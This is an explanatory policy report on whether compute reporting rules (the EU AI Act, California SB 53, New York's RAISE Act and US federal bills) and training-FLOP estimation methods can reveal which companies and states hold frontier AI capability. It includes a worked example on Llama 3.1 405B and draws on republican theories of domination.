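# Compute reporting and chip verification as evidence of who holds frontier AI capability

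## What would an assessor of AI power need to know, and why start with computing power?

Compute reporting means requiring companies to tell a public authority how much computing work they put into AI systems and where they do it. Chip verification is a set of methods, many of them still proposals, for confirming where AI chips are after sale and what kind of work they are used for. Governments and researchers took up both ideas mainly for safety and export control. Both might also supply evidence of which companies and states have frontier capability, the ability to build or run AI systems that match or nearly match the strongest in existence.

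Anyone assessing whether one holder of AI has too much power, whether a regulator, legislature, court, researcher, journalist or AI system, starts at a disadvantage because the holder has most of the relevant facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average fell partly because the team rewrote the questions and added some secretive companies, and partly because companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training figure in 2024 but not in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six developers, including Google, OpenAI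 and xAI, that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Specialists don't have much better information. Erben, Negele and colleagues advised the European Commission on how to measure training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), and they admit that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal talks with company employees.

### When is power too much?

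One developed answer comes from republicanism, a tradition in political theory that goes back to ancient Rome and treats domination as the central political wrong. According to Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, a person is dominated in a choice when another agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do so. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time and happens not to. The worker can speak only because the employer allows it. Republicans traditionally call such power "arbitrary", meaning unchecked. Good behaviour by a powerful company therefore proves little, and the assessor has to find out what the company could do and who could stop it.

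Frank Lovett, another theorist in the tradition, makes the idea easier to apply. In *Domination and Distributive Justice*, Lovett (2009) describes domination, roughly, as arbitrary power over dependent people. Lovett's fuller account of 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) summarises, has three elements. First, the weaker party depends on the relationship, meaning that they would lose a lot by leaving. Second, the other party has more power. Third, that power is arbitrary, because no effective rules or procedures known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it.

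Data on computing power are mainly useful for assessing the imbalance of power. If one company can train a model that needs a hundred thousand chips, and its rivals and its government cannot, a count of chips will show the difference. The data are less useful for assessing dependency, because a hospital that has built its records around one firm's model may be unable to leave even if ten other firms own equally large clusters. They also do not measure arbitrariness, since the chip count is the same whether courts and a parliament can restrain the company or nobody can. A duty to report may help others to restrain the company, but filing a report does not itself reduce its power.

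Theorists disagree about whether domination requires unequal power. In 2018, Andreas Schmidt imagined two equally matched gunslingers, each able to kill the other at will, and argued that each dominates the other. Lovett accepted the point in 2022 and dropped the requirement of unequal power. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae defends the requirement, arguing that theorists who give it up must also give up much else in the ordinary idea of domination. If MacRae is right, proof that two states have equal computing power would count for a good deal, but on Lovett's later view it would not show that either is safe from the other. On either view, an assessor of AI power would need evidence about more than chips.

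### The basic terms

Compute means either the computing work that goes into building and running AI systems or the capacity to do that work. The number of FLOP measures the work, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the capacity, which is how fast a chip or a group of chips works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A machine that runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (a one followed by twenty zeros) for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10²⁶ FLOP.

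An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. A cluster is many AI chips linked by fast networks so that they can work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

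A training run sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers or actions. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model serves millions of people, and over its life inference can use far more compute than training did. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The assessor therefore has to ask about a company's capacity to build a frontier model and its capacity to run one for very many users or in very many copies, because a company may have one without the other.

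The difference between FLOP and FLOP/s matters for the republican question too. A training run's total FLOP measures what a developer has already done, while a cluster's speed in FLOP/s limits what its user could do next in a given time. Pettit's account depends on what the powerful could do. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the two measures for a similar reason. An observer can work out from a cluster's specifications whether it could train a system of a given size, even if nobody has yet used it that way.

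### Whose compute is it?

Up to four parties may be involved in one cluster. The owner has title to the chips. The operator runs the site, including its power supply, cooling and network connections. The customer rents time on the chips. The developer controls the model: it holds the weights and decides who may use the model and for what. Sometimes a single company fills all four roles, but in 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that most AI development took place on rented chips, which developers reached over the internet. Outside China, three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) held most of the data centres that could train large models.

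Each party has a different kind of control. Whoever physically holds the chips can shut everyone else out, if necessary by disconnecting the chips. The customer decides what the chips work on while the contract lasts. The developer's control can outlast both arrangements, because weights are data that can be moved to other machines, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run. But once the weights are published or stolen, others can run the model without the developer's permission.

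A register of chip owners could be completely accurate and still lead an assessor to the wrong company as the holder of a frontier model. This is one reason to record the compute provider as well as the amount of compute. Wan and colleagues score developers separately on whether they disclose the amount of compute, the type and number of chips, and the compute provider.

### Why regulators look at compute first

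The case for starting with compute, despite these complications, is that everything else that goes into AI is harder to observe. Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the trained model that results, on four properties: detectability (how easily an outsider can notice it), excludability (how easily its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiability (how easily anyone can measure it), and supply-chain concentration (how few suppliers produce it).

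| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the last column helps explain why an assessor of power has to use compute as a proxy for trained models. The assessor would most like to know about the models themselves, but they are hard to detect and quantify.

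Computing power can be tracked mainly because it is physical. Anyone with access can count chips, and each chip has a known speed. A large cluster needs permits, a grid connection and a building that may cover several football fields, and in 2024 such a facility could cost several billion dollars. Only a few firms can supply the hardware. At the time of Sastry and colleagues' paper, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Those shares may shift, but with so few suppliers, sales records ought to exist in only a few places.

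Another advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows the figure before releasing the model, as Erben and colleagues point out, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. They add that a third party such as a cloud provider could potentially check the figure without seeing the developer's proprietary information. Lawmakers have therefore set compute thresholds, which are amounts of compute above which legal duties apply. However, Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened.

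The case for starting with computing power has gaps. Sastry and colleagues concede that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts or whether it does AI work at all. The case also grew out of safety regulation, where regulators usually have to decide whether a particular model deserves closer scrutiny, and one figure for that model may be enough to trigger it. An assessor of power has to compare holders, so one company's figure means little without figures for the others, including those that do not want to supply them.

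### Five tests for ground truth

An assessor of AI power needs ground truth, meaning data reliable enough to test other claims against. With it, the assessor could check a company's claim to a parliament that it is one of many equals, or a ministry's warning that a rival state has pulled ahead. A source of compute data counts as ground truth only if it is correct, complete, attributed to the right party, current, and open to the assessor.

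The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and activities, and the IAEA (2013) describes a right and an obligation to verify that the declaration is correct and complete. Verifying correctness means gaining assurance that the state has not diverted declared material to weapons, while verifying completeness means gaining assurance that it has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors historically began with correctness. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and according to a US Department of Energy chronology (2021), its Board reaffirmed in 1995 that the agreements should also be used to verify completeness. Completeness is still harder to verify. According to an article in the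 IAEA's own bulletin, inspectors cannot do so effectively unless the state cooperates closely.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, separating checks on declared uses of large-scale compute from checks that there are no undeclared ones. A developer that reports one training run accurately but leaves out a larger one has filed a correct but incomplete report. That omission distorts a comparison between holders of AI capability far more than an error of a few per cent in the reported run would.

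Compute reporting differs from nuclear safeguards in scope, however. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever the state has control, while a compute report covers only what the rule behind it requires. A report can therefore meet every legal requirement and still omit most of what an assessor of power wants to know, such as how much compute a company has available for inference.

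Given the four parties, a figure passes the test of attribution only if it shows who controlled the work, not just who owned the chips. Figures must also be current because the quantities change quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a year-old figure for the leading model's compute would be too low by a factor of four or five.

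Whether data are open to an assessor depends on who the assessor is. A number in a regulator's sealed file may be ground truth for the regulator but useless to a court or a journalist who can't see it. There are serious reasons to seal the file, since Sastry and colleagues expect a regulator's collected reports to attract both commercial and state spies. But secrecy also carries a risk that should concern republicans in particular. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. An agency that alone knew where all the compute was, and answered to nobody for how it used that knowledge, would itself hold unchecked power.

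## What must developers report about their training runs?

Some laws require developers to report their training compute to a public authority. Others use training compute only to decide which developers have other duties, such as publishing a safety plan, and a developer can comply with those laws without telling anyone its total. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting and also uses compute to decide which developers have other duties. California and New York use compute only to decide who is covered, as do most of the bills in the US Congress that mention it.

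### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much compute, so the category includes models far below the frontier. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

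Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the contents, which include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the model's energy consumption. Dividing total FLOP by training time gives the hardware's average speed, and so a rough idea of the cluster's size. The provider hands over the documentation only when a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, requests it. Providers of free, open-source models whose weights and architecture are public are exempt, unless the model belongs to the Act's top category.

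The EU AI Act's top category for general-purpose models is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission must amend the threshold when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The threshold had not changed as of 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

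According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, the notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it.

The duty to notify begins when a provider knows that a model *will* cross the compute threshold, so the Commission can learn of a model before it exists. Companies set aside chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start pre-training, the large run that builds a model's general abilities. A company that plans to use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP should notify within two weeks of making that estimate. A company that plans to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP need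 not notify yet, but it should keep tracking its compute, because later training of the same model counts towards the total and may push it over the threshold.

Erben and colleagues, who considered several moments for notification, also proposed the point at which a company commits resources to pre-training. That point makes sense because plans may still change before it, and a regulator notified after it has less time to prepare. Erben and colleagues also wanted more clarity about how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines say that a notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that crossing is "reasonably likely", which is still open to interpretation.

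Early notice is more useful to a safety regulator than to someone comparing companies, because the figure reported is a forecast and the company may later shorten or extend the run. The company must record the final total in its technical documentation, which the AI Office sees only if it asks.

Updates pose a similar problem. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. This saves companies from notifying the Commission again with every update, but it also lets a company improve a model a great deal without a new notification.

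A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the top category despite the compute used. The provider bears the burden of proof, and safety measures do not count as grounds for an exemption. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and it strongly advises the provider to add any other information that bears on capability, including the model's architecture, number of weights and number of training examples. A provider that contests the classification may therefore tell the Commission much more than one that accepts it.

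#### Whose name is on the notification?

The provider is whoever places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. If company A pays company B to develop a model and then markets it, A is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product there, that other company is the provider. In each case the notification links a compute figure to the firm that brings the model to market. The guidelines' short list of what a notification must contain does not include the chip owner, the site or the cloud provider, so the notification may fail the test of attribution even when its compute figure is correct.

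Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it is below one third and would not normally have to notify the Commission, although training its own model with the same amount would have crossed the notification threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

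#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year; its power to do so began on 2 August 2026. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider. Under Article 101 of the Act, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

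The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" rather than fines, according to its official questions and answers. The AI Office has held these dialogues with providers since 2025. But *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that, within weeks of enforcement beginning, the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which suggests that the Commission was more concerned with security than with counting compute. Even so, they showed that it was ready to demand information from many companies at once. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers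 to make sure their documentation is complete and consistent, and to prepare for requests for information, documents or access to models.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, which leaves a temporary gap for older models. Training compute has grown so fast that few of those models are likely to still be at the frontier.

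### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

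All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering such things as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments in the release report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, these larger developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

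None of these documents has to include the amount of compute. If a company reports as a frontier developer, an assessor can infer that it has crossed 10²⁶ operations or has started a run intended to do so. The assessor cannot tell whether it used 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁷, which differ by a factor of about 45.

The revenue test is also a poor measure of what a company can build, though it may be a fair measure of how much paperwork the company can afford. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products on sale could train a model as strong as any in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

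New York's RAISE Act also uses thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Its main duties, due to begin in January 2027, are to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It does not require developers to report a compute total either. Illinois's legislature passed its own frontier AI measure in 2026. The measure was awaiting signature that June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws.

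### Federal rules and bills

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York use comes from an abandoned federal rule, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order used a law on defence production to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report any training under way or planned, the results of safety tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them. The order did not list a run's total compute, but the information about the weights would directly show who held a model, which the EU's notification does not. The order also set separate duties for owners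 of large clusters and for cloud providers with foreign customers.

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. Companies would have notified BIS of runs above the threshold that were under way or planned for the next six months. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

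The current federal approach is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require some form of disclosure. The three in the table define who is covered differently. Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the House in March. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is also from July.

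| Bill | Who would be covered | What they would hand over, to whom and when | Compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Companies offering a model that meets any of four tests: high performance at risky tasks, over 10 million monthly users, over 10 million monthly downloads, or training above 10²⁶ operations | Details of data, testing and computing power, to the Federal Trade Commission and the public, under rules due within a year of enactment | Yes, for training and operation |
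| FRONTIER Act | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with high revenue and AI spending | A public report at each release; from larger developers, a yearly ownership statement and quarterly risk summaries to the Commerce Department | Not among the listed contents |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Providers of models that perform, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing serious risks | Access to the model for the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, and an entry in a federal registry | No |

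Of the three, only Beyer's bill would cover inference as well as training, by requiring information on the computing power used to operate a model. However, it requires only "information on" computing power, not a total in FLOP, and leaves the details to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It also exempts fully open-source models and allows companies to redact their submissions for security reasons.

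Disclosures under the FRONTIER Act would give an assessor more information about a developer's owners than about its compute. A large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. A laboratory with heavy spending but almost no revenue would not be covered, because a developer must meet both thresholds. The statement would have to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of a privately held company, or 50 per cent or more of a publicly traded one. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

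Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. That body could demand access to any records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. It might see compute records in the process, but it would not be responsible for counting compute. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not lower it. If developers learn to build frontier models with less compute, some could fall below the threshold and no longer be covered, even as their models become more capable.

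Warner's bill avoids this problem by defining covered models by what they can do. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, would develop and periodically revise the tests that decide which models qualify. This comes closer to what an assessor of power wants to know, but it makes it harder for developers to predict which models will be covered. A developer can work out before training whether a run will pass 10²⁶ operations, but it cannot be sure how the finished model will do on tests that the board may have changed by then.

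The bill would affect who holds frontier capability as well as record it. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, access to each covered model's weights and to the software needed to run it. King & Spalding note that the government could not block a release, since the agency would only offer guidance that companies could ignore. But the agency would gain access to every covered company's strongest model before the public did. Republicans in Pettit's sense would want to know who checks what the agency does with that access.

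In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced another disclosure bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's requirements for certain AI companies.

All of these are proposals. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended, and any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Federal legislation could also reduce what states collect. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act as part of a wider framework called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the June draft of that act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed such a clause without its own compute-reporting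 requirement, an assessor in the United States might have less information than now.

### Models used only inside a company

A company's most powerful model may be one it has not released. The company could use that model to write software, run its business or do research on the next model, and a rule that applies only on release would not cover these uses.

It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would probably be covered, while one that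 used it to help design its next model could argue that it was not.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market. The Act makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Even on this reading, some connection with the EU seems necessary. If a company trained a model in Texas and its staff used it only there, the company probably would not have to notify the Commission.

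Early notification narrows this gap. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe should notify before the main training run, so the AI Office may know of the model during the months when only the company's own staff can use it. The gap remains for models that the company never intends to offer in Europe or has not yet decided to offer there.

California's law covers internal models more clearly, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on training, not release. The quarterly summaries from the larger companies deal specifically with internal use. They can reveal to the state that a company sees risks in models the public has never used, but they don't have to include how much compute went into those models or how many copies are running. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty, requiring a large developer to submit a disclosure statement before it could continue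 developing a frontier model. Warner's bill would apply only once a provider introduces a model into commerce, and Beyer's only to companies that provide use of a model or services from it, so a model used only inside the company could fall outside both bills.

Governments' own training runs are even harder to observe. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American rules and bills cover commercial developers. A developer that sells nothing in Europe and does no business in the United States would not have to report training runs of any size under any of them.

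## How is training compute counted, and can a declared figure be checked?

Developers estimate a training run's total FLOP in one of two standard ways, based on either the hardware or the model. In a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues stress that both methods give only approximations. The main published test of whether a declared figure is believable is how well the two estimates agree.

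### Two ways of counting

The hardware method multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer used, how long they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 write this as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. Chips never reach their peak in practice, because they have to wait for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent. The peak itself depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. A developer that uses the peak for the wrong precision can therefore be out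 by a factor of two.

The parameter method needs no information about the hardware. Parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model processes as one unit. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change, and it takes about four more. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the texts, but for most models that work is a small part of the total.

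Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and the developer should count only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all 400 billion parameters into the formula would give about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times too high and well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

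### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an old model, but Meta disclosed an unusual amount about it. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure.

The hardware method can be applied to Meta's training run, which used up to 16,384 H100s at a measured utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage. Each H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP/s at the precision Meta used. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16,384 chips would perform about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and take roughly 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

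That calculation shows that Meta's figure is plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the 68 days come from that same figure. A cross-check needs a separate record of time. Meta published one, and Microsoft's model catalogue reproduces it on the page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. It lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, this gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 per cent more than Meta's total. Spread over 16,384 chips, the hours come to 78 days rather than 68.

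Lost time probably explains much of the difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day period and reported useful training for a little over 90 per cent of that time. The GPU-hours may also include training after the main run, which the 3.8 × 10²⁵ figure excludes.

An outsider who didn't know Meta's utilisation would have to guess it. The European Commission assumed 50 per cent in its worked examples, and at that rate the same GPU-hours give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 1.4 times Meta's figure. Knowing the size of the cluster wouldn't have helped much either, because it had 24,000 chips and anyone who assumed that all of them were used to train the model would have overestimated by half.

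### What goes into the total?

The formulas are simple, but developers also need to know which work to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act covers more, because its threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower test, which would count work that updates the final model's parameters, or that creates training material that depends on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model.

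| Computing work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data that stays private | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another model | Leave out | Usually leave out |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Leave out | Usually leave out |
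| Training models that are later merged | Count all of it | Count any shared base once, then add each model's further training |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

#### Reinforcement learning

Training after the main pre-training run used to add very little compute. Erben and colleagues guess that teaching Llama 3.1 405B from example answers took about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimate that about 20 per cent of the compute was spent after pre-training.

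Much of the newer work is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the kinds of attempt that score well. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Applying the parameter formula only to the training examples would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. The hardware method would include all of it, because the chips are running during both steps, but it can't separate out compute that shouldn't be counted.

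#### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data are training data that a model has generated. Under the European Commission's rule, a provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. When Meta prepared training data for Llama 3, it typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best one. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a model writes 20 answers of equal length and one is kept, generation takes about 40 operations per parameter for every token kept, compared with about six for training on that token once.

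Erben and colleagues wanted to leave most synthetic data out of the count because it is difficult to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They also didn't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. Similarly, the Commission exempts public data because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Under this exemption, however, two companies could train identical models on identical data and correctly report different totals, because one generated the data privately and the other found it online.

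Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's total leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models, and under this rule the large model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not appear in the smaller models' totals. The rule is reasonable because nobody knows how to divide a teacher's training compute among all its students. But it also means that an assessor of power can learn little from one model's low total about what else its developer has.

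#### Merged, updated and modified models

Developers sometimes combine the weights of several models into one. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that builds ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a single mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models tends to draw on abilities the models already have. They concede that developers could exploit this rule. The European Commission requires providers to count the training of all the weights they combine, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much.

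When a provider keeps updating its own model, the later training counts towards the original model's total. A figure that was accurate when the provider filed it can therefore be too low a few months later.

A company that modifies another's model may be unable to apply the European Commission's one-third test because it doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model in the top category. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's actual training compute would be almost four times that. Whether the modifying company has to notify may therefore depend on how much the original developer chose to disclose. The modifying company also needs to document only its modification, so a regulator that wanted the full total would have to combine both companies' records.

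California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed amount instead. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a separate model. A fixed amount is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing how much compute the original developer used.

### Checking a figure against the developer's own records

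The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. These rules are reasonable for a forecast made before training, but they leave the regulator to determine whether the provider's judgement was sound.

Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the hardware and parameter estimates. They did this for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research that they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Honest estimates can differ by that much. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. They don't say exactly how a regulator should treat a smaller gap, such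 as a factor of 5, but an obvious next step would be to ask for the inputs behind both estimates.

The Commission didn't adopt the proposal that every provider submit both estimates, and its guidelines let each provider choose its method. The AI Office can still request the information it would need to compare the two estimates, but the comparison happens only if the office decides to make it.

A regulator could also estimate training compute from energy records, using the electricity consumed to work out how many hours the chips ran and then how much compute they performed. At the H100's rated 700 watts, for example, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours correspond to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Real records would be harder to interpret because chips don't always draw their rated power and a site's electricity bill includes cooling and other work. Erben and colleagues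 say the data would have to be sufficiently detailed. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption but accepts an estimate, and one derived from the provider's own chip-hours would add no independent evidence.

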